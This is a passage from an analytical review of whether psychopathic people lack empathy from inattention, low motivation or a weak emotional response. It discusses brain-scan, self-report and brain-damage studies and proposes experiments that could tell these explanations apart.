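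Groat acknowledges that support for the hypotheses was mixed, but still describes the results as supportive of motivational frameworks because empathy varied with the person and the context. That is too generous, because Newman's attention theory also predicts variation between contexts, and an emotional deficit that people can sometimes work around would also produce it. The direction of the changes would have distinguished the motivation explanation from these alternatives, but it was often the opposite of what that explanation predicted. These students may not have cared about catching liars. But then the researchers need to find out before the experiment what students do care about, or they could say the same about any failed incentive.

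Klein and Hodges knew that people generally like money, so they could predict how payment would affect empathic accuracy. Psychologists can also measure motives without relying on what people say about them. *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions* (2023) studied psychopathic traits in 125 people from outside clinical settings. It combined questionnaires and a behavioural task with recordings of tiny facial muscle movements, which show how people react to scenes of friendly or hostile interactions. By measuring motives this way first, a researcher could predict who will respond to which incentive.

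If a man works hard for a reward in other tasks, but the same reward does not increase his response to people in pain, low motivation is a poor explanation of why that response is weak. If the reward did increase it, that would be evidence for low motivation but, like a successful instruction to empathise, it would not show that his emotional response was normal.

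## Does part of the emotional response stay impaired?

A man may notice a colleague crying and have nothing against helping her, but still walk past because he feels little at the sight. James Blair's theory is a detailed version of this affective-deficit explanation.

### How distress teaches restraint

*Responding to the emotions of others* (Blair, 2005) treats facial expressions as signals that teach the person who sees them. Most people find a frightened or sad face unpleasant without having to learn this, so it works as a punishment. Suppose a four-year-old boy pushes another child over to get a toy, and the other child cries. The boy finds the crying unpleasant and comes to associate that feeling with pushing. After a few such incidents, the thought of pushing someone feels bad, so he holds back even when no adult is watching. Blair argues that this learning depends on the amygdala,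 as other learning from unpleasant events does.

A child who barely reacts to crying learns little from it, even with repetition. In standard models of conditioning, a learned aversion levels off at the strength of the punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two boys push other children to get a toy they both value at 5, and that the crying that follows has a strength of 10 for the first boy and 2 for the second. The first boy's aversion to pushing soon rises above 5, and he stops. The second boy's aversion never rises above 2, so he keeps pushing, however many children he makes cry.

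Parents often respond to bad behaviour by pointing out how upset the victim is, a technique called empathy induction. Blair cites a 1997 study by Wootton and others in which this and other positive forms of parenting were associated with less antisocial behaviour in healthy children but had no significant effect in children with psychopathic tendencies. Empathy induction tells a child to attend to someone else's distress, so if inattention were the whole problem, it should help these children at least as much as others. However, the study looked at positive parenting in general, and parents may give up on gentle methods with a child who ignores them.

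Blair also cites measurements of bodily arousal. Adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies showed weaker skin conductance responses (a measure of sweating) to sad faces. Two older studies found weaker bodily responses to things associated with another person's distress, though a third did not. These findings support the idea that the default response is weak, but do not show that it stays weak when people try to empathise.

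Blair thought that psychopathic people understand other people's minds normally, since three of the four studies available to him had found no impairment. His theory therefore predicts that a psychopathic man who is told to empathise with a frightened woman should be able to look at her face and say what she feels, but his bodily response to her fear should still be weaker than that of other people who are also trying. Even if the instruction strengthens his response for a moment, it cannot replace years of missed learning, so the idea of hurting her should still bother him less than most people.

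### Imagining someone else's pain

Decety and colleagues tested whether taking another person's perspective restores the response. Of the 121 prisoners in the study, 37 had PCL-R totals of at least 30, 44 were in the middle range and 40 had low scores. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet in everyday situations, such as a finger caught in a drawer or a hand resting safely on its handle. Before each block of photographs, the researchers told them to imagine the situations happening either to themselves or to someone else. The researchers confirmed with eye-tracking that the men were looking at the photographs, and interviewed them afterwards to check that they had followed the instructions.

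When the psychopathic men imagined the injuries happening to themselves, they responded at least as strongly as the low-scoring men. Their response was stronger in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, two regions that respond reliably to pain. The right amygdala responded in all three groups.

When the men imagined the injuries happening to someone else, the pattern reversed, and the psychopathic men responded less than the low-scoring men in the insula and several other regions. Across the sample, men with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the right amygdala (a correlation of −0.258) and the anterior insula (−0.272). Each correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation between the men. Factor 2 scores had nearly the same correlation with the insula response (−0.254), so the insula result is not specific to the emotional side of psychopathy.

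A simple attention explanation doesn't easily account for this, because the men were looking at the pictures and had been told to think about someone else's injury. The motivation explanation fits better. A man has obvious reasons to care about his own finger, and those reasons don't apply when he imagines that the finger belongs to a stranger.

The result seems to contradict the Dutch scanning study, in which the instruction brought patients' responses close to normal, but the two studies gave different instructions. The Dutch patients had to feel with the people in the film, while Decety's prisoners only had to imagine that an injury was happening to someone else, which a person can do without trying to feel anything. Decety and colleagues also didn't test the men without instructions, so they could not tell whether imagining another person raised the men's responses from an even lower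 level. And their photographs showed no faces, so the men did not see the frightened and sad expressions that matter most in Blair's theory.

Other researchers have found a similar difference between self and other. Decety and colleagues cite a study of young people with psychopathic traits, whose amygdala and insula responded less than normal when they imagined injuries to others but not when they imagined their own. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, Branchadell, Poy and colleagues (2024) used electrodes to measure the late positive potential, a slow brain response that reflects sustained attention to something important, in 100 female students in Spain. Students with higher callousness scores had a smaller response to pictures of injuries when they imagined a stranger being hurt (a correlation of −0.24). When they imagined themselves being hurt, the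 correlation was −0.15 and not significant. The gap between these correlations is small, but callousness still predicted the response to a stranger's pain (−0.21) after the researchers removed what that response shared with those in the other conditions.

Branchadell and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Decety, Lewis and Cowell. Participants saw pictures of other people in pain and focused on either how much it would hurt or how much concern they felt. Those with more psychopathic traits had a weaker late response only when they focused on their concern. This is nearly the opposite of "can but don't", because the difference appeared when the researchers asked about caring. The result also seems to conflict with Arbuckle and Shane's study, in which an instruction to increase concern reduced or removed the difference between offenders. This may be because Arbuckle and Shane asked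 participants to produce more concern, while Decety, Lewis and Cowell asked theirs to notice how much they had.

Decety's scanning study also found that when the psychopathic men imagined someone else in pain, they had more activity than low-scoring men in the ventral striatum, a region that becomes active when people expect a reward. This activity increased with Factor 1 scores (0.212). Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may find other people's distress pleasant or exciting.

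The men may have enjoyed the pictures, but the evidence is thin. The ventral striatum also helps guide goal-directed behaviour, so its activity alone does not show enjoyment. Decety and colleagues say that the activity was correlated with Factor 1 and not Factor 2, but their results table lists a similar association with Factor 2 at almost the same location. If the men did enjoy the pictures, Blair's theory would also need an addition, because a weak response to distress explains indifference but not pleasure.

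### Working out a hidden emotion

According to Blair's theory, psychopathic people can identify what others feel, at least when the signs are clear enough. *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (Deming, Dargis and colleagues, 2020) tested a harder version of this skill in 94 male prisoners in Wisconsin. Each picture showed two people interacting, with a shape covering one person's face. In half the trials, the prisoner chose which of two emotional faces belonged behind the shape. In the other half, he only had to match the shape.

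Men with higher PCL-R totals were less accurate about fear, sadness and happiness, but not anger, compared with their accuracy for neutral scenes. The effects were modest, equivalent to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3.

Psychopathy was unrelated to the men's overall accuracy on the emotion task relative to the shape task, which makes the three specific results harder to interpret. If men with high psychopathy scores were slightly better than others at neutral scenes, they would appear worse at emotional ones by comparison.

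Deming and colleagues had predicted that men with higher scores would have less brain activity during the emotion task in general, but they found a reduction only in the fear trials. The areas with less activity included the left anterior insula and neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, the right precuneus, and parts of the visual and parietal cortex.

Many versions of the affective-deficit explanation would predict a specific problem with fear. But the fear scenes contained threats such as a spider or an attacker with a bat, so the men's weak response may have been to the threat rather than to the other person's fear. Finding no brain difference for sadness and happiness is also weak evidence that there was none, because there were only 14 trials for each emotion and the researchers searched the whole brain.

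The accuracy results fit Blair's theory less well. The largest shortfall was for happiness, but when Blair wrote, no study had found that psychopathic people had trouble with happy faces. He suggested that happy faces might be too easy to recognise for a problem to show. Deming's task may have been hard enough to reveal a problem, although happiness was still the easiest emotion.

Deming and colleagues cite two other experiments that cast doubt on whether understanding is intact. Brook and Kosson found that psychopathic offenders were less accurate at judging the feelings of people who described emotional events from their own lives on video. Shamay-Tsoory and others found that psychopathy was associated with poorer judgements of what people felt but not of what they believed. A psychopathic man might therefore know what his victim believes about her bank account but be less certain how frightened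 she is. This would be a problem with cognitive empathy, and it could occur even when he is trying.

### Women in prison

Nearly all of this research on offenders concerns men. In *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* (2022), Yoder, Harenski and colleagues gave Decety's task to 109 female prisoners, 27 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. PCL-R scores did not significantly predict activity in any brain region, whether the women imagined their own pain or someone else's.

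This apparent failure to repeat Decety's result may reflect a less sensitive analysis. Decety and colleagues examined regions chosen in advance, while Yoder and colleagues searched the whole brain, where a correlation had to be about 0.3 to pass even the first statistical threshold. That search would probably have missed an effect the size of those in the men, about 0.26.

Yoder and colleagues did find differences in connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. When women with higher Factor 1 scores imagined someone else's pain, regions involved in social understanding had stronger connections with regions for movement and touch. Women with higher Factor 2 scores had weaker connections among the social regions themselves. The researchers suggest that women with high Factor 1 scores mirror the physical side of another person's pain without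 the unpleasant emotion. This is a guess, because they had no ratings of how the women felt.

For an earlier study, *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* (2021), Yoder, Harenski and colleagues showed 107 female prisoners scenes in which one person deliberately harmed or helped another. After each scene, the women saw a face with an emotional expression and judged whether one of the two people had felt that way. Women with higher PCL-R scores were as accurate and as confident as the others. This conflicts with Deming's results in men, though the tasks differed and the women saw the expression instead of having to infer it. The samples in the two Yoder studies are so similar in age, size and setting that many of the same women may have taken part in both. The studies are therefore probably not independent evidence about women.

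### Is the amygdala at fault?

The 2021 study also found no reduction in amygdala activity in women with high scores. This result alone is little evidence for or against Blair's theory, because the amygdala did not respond more to harm than to help in the sample as a whole, which left no overall effect in which to find a deficit. The study also had no neutral scenes, so it could not rule out that the amygdala responded to harm and help alike.

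Deming's study provides better counter-evidence. Across all 94 men, the left amygdala responded more to fear scenes than to neutral ones, so the task did produce a response, but PCL-R scores did not predict how strong the response was. In Decety's study, psychopathic men's amygdalas responded when they imagined their own pain. Shane and Groat likewise found no group difference in the amygdala when participants only watched.

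A few studies have found stronger responses. Decety and colleagues mention a small experiment in which psychopathic participants had more right amygdala activity than others when looking at unpleasant pictures. They also cite a study of 200 young adults that may partly explain why results conflict. People with more of the interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker amygdala responses to fearful faces, while those with a more impulsive lifestyle had stronger responses to angry ones. Someone can reach a PCL-R total of 30 by scoring high on both, so the two tendencies could partly cancel out in a group average.

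A meta-analysis of brain scans during many kinds of task still gives Blair some support. It found decreased amygdala activity in psychopathy, according to the 2022 paper by Yoder and colleagues. But it also found increased activity in the insula and nearby frontal cortex, so the weak insula responses that Decety and Deming both found do not seem to reflect a general weakness of the region. The evidence fits a reduced response to other people's distress better than an amygdala that responds weakly to everything.

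### What people report about themselves

Meta-analyses of empathy in psychopathy, which combine much larger numbers of people, also challenge the division between intact understanding and impaired feeling. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) summarises two meta-analyses that each found significant deficits in both affective and cognitive empathy, with only slightly larger effects for affective empathy. Radecki and colleagues cite meta-analyses that also found the cognitive deficit in test performance, so it does not come only from questionnaires.

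In Radecki and colleagues' data, men with high psychopathy scores reported less empathic concern and less perspective-taking than the 289 men with low scores. The difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for concern, but the difference in concern remained when they accounted for perspective-taking. It also remained after they controlled for race and drug use. Some men with high scores may therefore take other people's perspectives less because they care less, which would make part of the cognitive deficit motivational.

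Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University found a similar division outside prison in a survey of 300 adults, published in *Personality and Individual Differences* as *On the relationship between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy, affective empathy, and empathic concern*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* that the survey found egocentric people mainly lack concern, while callous people lack both concern and affective empathy. Antisocial traits were associated only with lower cognitive empathy. This matches the pattern in Radecki's prisoners, whose Factor 1 scores predicted low concern and whose Factor 2 scores predicted low perspective-taking.

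Empathy scores accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness in this survey, but only 8% of the variation in antisocial traits. The 58% figure is less impressive than it looks, because callousness and empathy questionnaires measure much the same thing, scored in opposite directions.

Radecki and colleagues also looked for physical differences in the brain. Men with higher Factor 1 scores had a larger cortical surface area in many regions. A statistical model based on surface area explained about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores among men whose data the researchers had not used to build it. The regions where high-psychopathy men had more surface area overlapped more with areas for sharing and responding to emotion than with areas for reasoning about minds.

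This finding is only loosely consistent with a lasting difference in emotional processing. Radecki and colleagues had expected reductions, because earlier studies had mostly found less grey matter in psychopathy. Surface area was also unrelated to the men's empathy scores, so the study doesn't link the physical difference to empathy.

### Not knowing one's own feelings

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions. They might notice a racing heart and a stomach ache without realising that they are anxious. Burghart and colleagues draw on theories in which people use their own feelings as clues to what others feel. According to these theories, someone who cannot read his own emotions will find it harder both to understand other people and to share what they feel.

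Burghart and colleagues gave questionnaires to 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. In both samples, the results fit the idea that people with more psychopathic traits have less empathy because they understand their own emotions less well. But everyone filled in all the questionnaires at the same time, so the study cannot show what caused what. The total empathy score combined concern, perspective-taking and a tendency to identify with fictional characters, and did not directly measure whether people share others' feelings. Among the patients, answers to the concern questions were too inconsistent with one another to form a reliable scale.

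Alexithymia probably does not explain the coldness central to psychopathy. Burghart and colleagues cite meta-analytic evidence that alexithymia is more strongly linked to Factor 2 than to Factor 1. In their own community sample, people who scored high on boldness, the confident and unflappable side of psychopathy, tended to have less alexithymia.

Alexithymia could affect what happens when a researcher tells someone to empathise. A man with alexithymia may have a bodily response to someone else's pain and not recognise it as a feeling. If the researcher asks him how strongly he feels, he may have to base his answer mostly on how strongly he thinks he ought to feel. His problem would then be recognising his emotional response, and training in that skill might help him more than a reminder to think about other people.

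### Reaching the right answer by another route

If a researcher tells a patient to share the feelings of a woman who has crushed her finger, the patient might instead work out how much it must hurt, or remember crushing his own. He can do either without being moved by her pain or wanting it to stop.

Decety's results show that the second route could work. Psychopathic prisoners had a normal or stronger response in pain-related brain regions when they imagined themselves in pain. If the Dutch patients followed the instruction to "feel with" someone by imagining their own hand in the film, that could have made their scans look nearly normal. The way the Dutch researchers chose their regions would not rule this out, because imagining a touch on one's own hand should activate the same regions.

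There is some evidence for the first route too. In Decety's study, men with higher scores on either factor had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, when they imagined someone else in pain. In the 2021 study by Yoder and colleagues, women with higher scores had more activity in the same region when they watched harmful scenes, and weaker connections between regions involved in processing emotion and understanding other people's minds. Yet they judged emotions as accurately as the other women. Yoder and colleagues suggest that such people rely on deliberate control to produce the same answers. But this region is active in many demanding tasks, so the extra activity may mean only that the women had to work harder.

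Brain activity can also look empathic when the person feels little emotion. Decety and colleagues describe an experiment in which young offenders with psychopathy watched people get hurt. Their brains' sensory and motor response was stronger than normal, but an early electrical response that reflects emotional arousal was missing. They seem to have registered what was happening to the other person's body without being upset by it.

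One objection is that ordinary people use these routes too. In the theories Burghart and colleagues describe, people normally empathize by consulting their own feelings. Blair suggests that people can respond to the sight of an injured hand simply because they have learned to associate such injuries with pain. If so, a psychopathic man who remembers his own crushed finger is empathizing in an ordinary way.

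Empathy that draws on one's own pain isn't necessarily fake. It matters more whether the feeling stays connected to the other person. Decety and colleagues cite research in which healthy participants felt more personal distress when they imagined themselves in someone's painful situation than when they imagined that person's feelings. A man remembering his own hurt finger may mainly want to stop thinking about it. If he responds normally to imagined pain of his own but only a little to a stranger's, he has part of what empathy requires. An instruction may help him use that part without supplying the rest.

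Researchers need to measure more than one thing to tell these possibilities apart. The table shows what to expect from a man who watches a woman in pain and does just one of the following.

| Measure | He works out that she is in pain | He recalls his own pain | He shares her pain | He shares it and cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what she feels | Correct | Usually correct | Correct | Correct |
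| Bodily arousal | Weak | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Match between his feelings and hers from moment to moment | Poor | Rough at best | Good | Good |
| Helping at a cost to himself when nobody asks | Unlikely | Unlikely | Mainly to relieve his own distress | Likely |

A correct answer reveals little, because it appears in every column. Ratings are more useful if they separate judgements from feelings. For example, *Psychopathic Traits and Empathy for Pain* (Daly, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' ratings of how intense the pain in a picture was separately from ratings of their own arousal. Someone who rates the pain as severe but his own arousal as low has probably understood the pain without sharing it, if he is honest and can read his own feelings.

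Bodily measures help with both of those problems. *Emotional and attentional anomalies* (2026) combined camera recordings of startle blinks with two brain responses, one that mainly reflects attention and another, the late positive potential, that reflects emotional processing. If a psychopathic man was told to empathise and then showed a normal attention response but a weak emotional one, that would fit Blair's theory well. But researchers can't tell from bodily arousal whether he is responding to the other person's pain or to a memory of his own.

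A better way to do that is to compare two people's feelings over time as they interact, because a man who recalls an old injury will have trouble matching his feelings to those of someone whose mood changes unexpectedly. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* describes a study that did this with pairs of friends, partners and strangers. The researchers measured empathic accuracy by comparing one person's guess about the other's feelings with what the other reported. They measured affective sharing by checking whether both people felt strong emotions at the same moments.

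Even a close match would not show that he cares. To learn that, researchers need to see whether he helps when it requires a sacrifice and nobody has asked him to. Yoder and colleagues did not measure this in their 2022 study, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the differences they found affect the women's behavior outside the scanner.

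## Which experiments could tell the readings apart?

A man's average response to other people's distress depends on how often he engages with it and how strongly he responds when he does. As a simple formula:

average response = chance of engaging × strength of the response once engaged

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two men each watch 100 short films of people in pain, and that 1 is the strongest possible response. Karl engages with 20 of the films and responds to each with a strength of 0.9. Tom engages with 90 but responds to each with a strength of only 0.2. Both men average 0.18 across the 100 films, so a researcher who has only their averages from passive viewing cannot tell them apart.

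If the researcher tells both men to empathise with everyone they see, they will engage nearly every time. Karl's average then rises to about 0.9, but Tom's stays at about 0.2. The instruction therefore distinguishes rare engagement from weak feeling, as long as neither man gets the same score in another way, such as by remembering an injury of his own.

In principle, the researcher could also tell Karl and Tom apart without an instruction, because Karl responds strongly to a few films and not at all to the rest, while Tom responds weakly to nearly all of them. But a brain scan of a single trial is very noisy, which is why researchers average over many trials.

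### Noticing and engaging

Karl could have a problem with attention or with motivation, since either would make him engage less often. Telling these apart requires another step in the formula, because a person has to notice distress before he can engage with it. The table gives invented values for three men who look identical when they just watch.

| | Attention problem | Motivation problem | Affective deficit |
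|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of engaging once he notices | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Strength of response | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **Average when just watching** | **0.18** | **0.18** | **0.18** |
| Average if he always notices | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Average if he always has reason to engage | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Average if both are true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

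An instruction to empathise directs a participant's attention to the other person's feelings and also gives him a reason to engage, because the researcher has asked him to. It therefore can't separate the effect of attention from that of motivation.

The scanning studies are some evidence against a complete incapacity for empathy in psychopathy, but they fit an attention problem just as well as a motivational one. Researchers often overlook this. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* attributes the reduced empathy to motivation rather than incapacity, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* interprets the effect of instructions in much the same way.

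Separating all three explanations would take several kinds of experiment.

| What researchers change or measure | Attention | Motivation | Affective deficit | Tried in psychopathy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cue draws the eyes to a distressed face without asking for feeling | Response becomes nearly normal | Little change | He may name the emotion better, but his response stays weak | In young people with callous traits |
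| A reward for empathising, without a cue | Little change, unless he starts looking for distress | Response becomes nearly normal | He tries harder, but his response stays weak | Only related tests in students |
| A free choice to empathise once he has noticed distress | Chooses it as often as others do | Chooses it less often | Chooses it normally, unless weak feelings make it unrewarding | Only in students, who said what they would do |
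| A competing task | Response falls more than other people's | No special effect, unless the task matters to him | Weak with or without the task | Yes, but mostly with threats to the participant |
| A later chance to help at a cost to himself | Helps normally if he noticed the distress | Helps little unless he gains from it | Helps little even if he noticed the distress | Yes, but rarely with a check on what he noticed |

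Paying a man to empathise makes other people's feelings his goal, so Newman's attention theory, like the motivation account, would predict a stronger response. A better incentive would make him value the other person without mentioning feelings. For example, researchers could tell him that the woman in the film will later be his partner in a game for money. He might still look at her more closely, so they should track his eye movements. If his response grew while he looked at the same things for the same length of time, motivation would be the more likely cause.

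### Drawing the eyes to fear

Sebastian, McCrory and colleagues (2013), in *Neural responses to fearful eyes in children with conduct problems*, came close to the ideal eye cue. They scanned 51 boys aged 10 to 16, of whom 17 had conduct problems and high callous traits, 17 had conduct problems and lower callous traits, and 17 had no conduct problems. The boys searched for a blue dot on fearful and calm faces. In half of the blocks, they knew the dot could appear only near the eyes, so they had to look there, but nobody asked them to name or share an emotion.

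The researchers expected the callous boys' amygdalas to respond more to fearful faces when a cue directed the boys to the eyes, but the response didn't increase. This counts against the attention explanation, though less than it first seems to, because the cue didn't strengthen the response in boys without conduct problems either. In those boys, the right amygdala responded more when they searched the whole face than when they focused on the eyes. Sebastian and colleagues suggest that the amygdala helps move a person's gaze to the eyes, so it responds less when the gaze is already there. If so, the cue may have removed part of the response that the researchers hoped to restore.

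In *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Muñoz Centifanti, Stickle and colleagues (2021) controlled which part of a face 73 students at English special schools looked at, without telling them where to look. Each face appeared with either its eyes or its mouth where the student was already looking. In the trials the researchers analysed, the face vanished after 150 milliseconds, too soon for the student to look elsewhere.

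Pupils with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear, but this link was significant only when they saw the mouth first. A direct comparison of the two conditions found no significant difference (p = 0.60), so the result does not clearly support the attention explanation.

In their second experiment, they openly told 34 young people in an American detention centre to look at the eyes, and repeated the instruction for half of them. They report that the training affected fear recognition for weeks, and that the most callous participants changed most. In the earlier experiment by Dadds's team, the benefit had disappeared once the instruction stopped. Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues suggest that those children may not have realised that looking at the eyes was useful, may not have been motivated to do it, or may have forgotten. So even telling children to look at the eyes leaves some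 doubt about whether their problem is attention or motivation.

Researchers have mostly recorded where adults look without trying to change it. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* reviews five such studies, most of them with forensic samples. In three, people with higher psychopathy scores looked less at the eyes, whatever emotion the face showed. But participants in these studies were trying to identify the emotion, so the eyes were relevant to their goal. If psychopathic people miss only what is irrelevant to their goal, they should have looked at the eyes normally.

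Experiments with a competing task instead test whether distress can interrupt someone who is busy. In *Emotional attentional capture in children with conduct problems*, Hodsoll, Lavie and Viding (2014) asked children to judge the orientation of a male face shown with two female faces, and tested whether irrelevant emotional expressions caught their attention. This task is closer to empathy than the startle experiments are. But Newman and Blair would both expect callous children to be less distracted by emotional faces, so the task would also need neutral distractions to separate their theories.

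### Paying people to understand others

No published experiment appears to have paid psychopathic offenders to empathise. The nearest evidence comes from Groat's study of students, whose accuracy often fell when the researchers tried to motivate them.

Money may be a poor incentive for these experiments. Ridinger and McBride (2015), in *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, paid ordinary people for correct answers on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Men's scores rose but women's fell, and both effects were larger when participants competed for the money. When the earnings went to charity, scores did not change significantly.

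A study of male prisoners might find that payment improves their accuracy, but payment improves ordinary men's accuracy too. The result would show that psychopathic men are unusual only if payment helped psychopathic prisoners more than other prisoners. The test also measures only whether people recognize feelings, not whether they share them.

### Choosing empathy after brain damage

The best recent test of free choice involved patients with brain damage rather than people with psychopathy. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) used the Empathy Selection Task, in which people repeatedly choose between empathising and doing something else. It compared 21 patients with damage to the amygdala on one side of the brain with 22 patients who had damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people.

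The researchers expected the amygdala patients to choose empathy more often than the others. They were thinking of patient SM, who struggles to recognise fear but once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger.

Participants did two versions of the task. The affective version was the original, with photographs of children. In the cognitive version, they chose between judging how another person would react to a picture and reporting their own reaction.

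A companion study by the same group, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, used the same versions with 13 patients with damage to this region, which is at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. Such damage can change personality so much that doctors have called the result "pseudopsychopathy". The researchers expected these patients to choose empathy less often than others.

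| Group | Chose to share feelings | Chose to judge another's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Amygdala study** | | |
| Amygdala damage | 43% | 37% |
| Damage elsewhere | 39% | 32% |
| No brain damage | 52% | 40% |
| **Prefrontal study** | | |
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 47% | 33% |
| Damage elsewhere | 44% | 33% |
| No brain damage | 37% | 31% |

Contrary to both predictions, the groups did not differ significantly in either study. The researchers concluded that both kinds of patient had normal motivation to empathise.

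The samples are too small to rule out important differences. For the affective version, the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval that runs from amygdala patients choosing empathy about 22 percentage points less often than healthy people to about 4 points more often. For the prefrontal patients, it runs from about 8 points less often to 28 points more often. Each study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger on a scale (Cohen's *f*) where 0.4 usually counts as large, although the researchers call an effect of 0.5 medium. Their Bayesian analyses put nearly all the probability on no meaningful difference, but these seem far too confident for groups this small.

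The groups differed most clearly in how unpleasant they found the task. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere found sharing a child's feelings more unpleasant than describing the child, but amygdala patients did not. *The emotional cost of caring* (Zhao, 2026), a commentary on the study, refers to this finding in its title. The difference appeared only in the affective version. People who find empathy less unpleasant should also choose it more often, but these patients didn't. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the patients may have a general emotional apathy, so that sharing a feeling and describing a face seem much the same to them.

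Measuring choice separately from accuracy is an advance, because a man who tries to understand his upset wife and gets it wrong needs different help from a man who could understand her but doesn't try, even though both men may seem equally cold to her. But neither study shows that its patients had poor accuracy and normal motivation. The prefrontal study did not test accuracy, and the amygdala patients recognised positive and negative reactions as well as the other groups did. Earlier research mostly found poor emotion recognition in people with damage to both amygdalas, whereas people with damage to only one often do well.

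The patients' age when the damage occurred matters even more. On average, the amygdala patients were 48 and had lived with the damage for 11 years; the prefrontal patients were 59 and had lived with it for 24. Most had therefore grown up with a normal brain. Someone who loses part of the amygdala at 37 has already done the childhood learning that Blair's theory is about. Kosakowski and Saxe (2018) cite evidence that early damage to the prefrontal cortex impairs social and moral reasoning more severely than later damage. The amygdala study is evidence against the idea that adults need two intact amygdalas to want to empathise, but it hardly tests Blair's theory.

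It is also unclear whether the two versions measure the same motivation. In the amygdala study, people's choices in the two versions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), but in the prefrontal study they were moderately related (0.39). With samples this small, the two correlations could differ by chance. If the true correlation is close to zero, there is no single "motivation to empathise", and researchers studying psychopathy would also have to test the motives for sharing feelings and for taking perspectives separately.

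Finally, the task reminds people on every trial that they could empathise. This helps separate motivation from attention, because nobody can miss the option, but it shows little about what people do without a reminder. The researchers note that prefrontal patients, like people with psychopathy, can "talk a good game" in a structured laboratory setting but behave quite differently outside it.

### Helping at a cost

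Damage to the same two regions does seem to affect generosity. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, people with damage to one part of the amygdala decided how much money to share with recipients ranging from those closest to them to a random stranger. They gave less than others overall, and their generosity fell more sharply as the recipient became more distant. Differences in empathy did not explain this. Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* adds that they were still willing to help those closest to them, except for one woman who was ungenerous even to her best friend.

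SciTechDaily's *How Brain Damage Illuminates the Pathways of Generosity* (2024) reports that people with ventromedial prefrontal damage were less willing to make an effort for others. According to ScienceBlog, damage to a nearby area made people more willing to help. A person might therefore choose empathy as often as anyone else but still help less.

Another reason to measure helping separately is that empathy doesn't always lead to it. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, 474 ordinary people decided how to divide money with someone else. Those who had to imagine the other person's feelings felt more empathy but gave no more. So if psychopathic offenders also gave no more after being told to empathise, this would not show that their empathy was fake.

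Researchers have studied helping and cooperation in psychopathy more than the other gaps in the evidence. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* found that violent offenders with more psychopathic traits cooperated less when they would meet the other player only once. This looks like self-interest, since the other player had no chance to retaliate. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* linked the emotional traits of psychopathy to making less effort for other people and being less reluctant to harm them. This fits both an affective deficit and not caring.

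These studies did not establish whether participants noticed someone's distress and responded to it before deciding whether to help. A better experiment would record participants' eye movements and bodily responses while they watched a person in pain, then let them give up money in private to reduce that person's pain. If psychopathic participants' eye movements and bodily responses were normal but they still gave less, they would have a problem with concern that neither inattention nor weak feelings could explain.

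### How the explanations could combine

A weak emotional response could make empathy less rewarding, so that a person empathizes less often and eventually stops looking for occasions to. A slight weakness might be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward a man gets from engaging with a friend's feelings is 10 times the strength of his emotional response, and that he engages only if the reward is greater than the effort, which is 8. He would engage with a response strength of 0.9, which gives a reward of 9, but not with a strength of 0.75, which gives 7.5.

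Psychopathic men may engage empathy less often and also respond less strongly when they do, which would fit the scanning results quite well. For example, if an ordinary man engages 80% of the time with a response strength of 0.9, his average response when just watching is 0.72. A psychopathic man who engages 24% of the time with a strength of 0.75 averages 0.18, a gap of 0.54. An instruction that makes both men engage every time reduces the gap to 0.15, which a small study could easily miss. The researchers would then report that the difference had disappeared, although part of the emotional response was still impaired.

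Some evidence suggests that social contact is less rewarding for people with psychopathic traits. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, surveyed 505 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits reported less enjoyment of positive social contact and more enjoyment of treating others callously. But weak feelings should also make empathy with someone who is suffering less unpleasant, as they perhaps did for the amygdala patients. Whether someone with weak feelings avoids empathy therefore depends on whether the weakness reduces the reward more than the unpleasantness.

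Causation could also run the other way, with inattention in childhood leading to a weak response, as Hamilton and colleagues propose. Some of the long-term research in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* linked low eye contact to the development of callous traits a year later, but only in children whose mothers responded less sensitively to them. This suggests that an early difference in attention can grow or fade depending on how other people react to it.

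In adults, it may be hard to tell whether a weak response led to inattention or inattention led to a weak response. Researchers would need to follow children over time, or change one factor and see whether the others change too. For example, they could reward adolescents for several months for noticing other people's feelings, and measure how strongly they respond when told to empathise, both before the training and after the rewards stop. If the strength of their response had not changed, lack of practice would be a less likely cause.

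### Different explanations for different people

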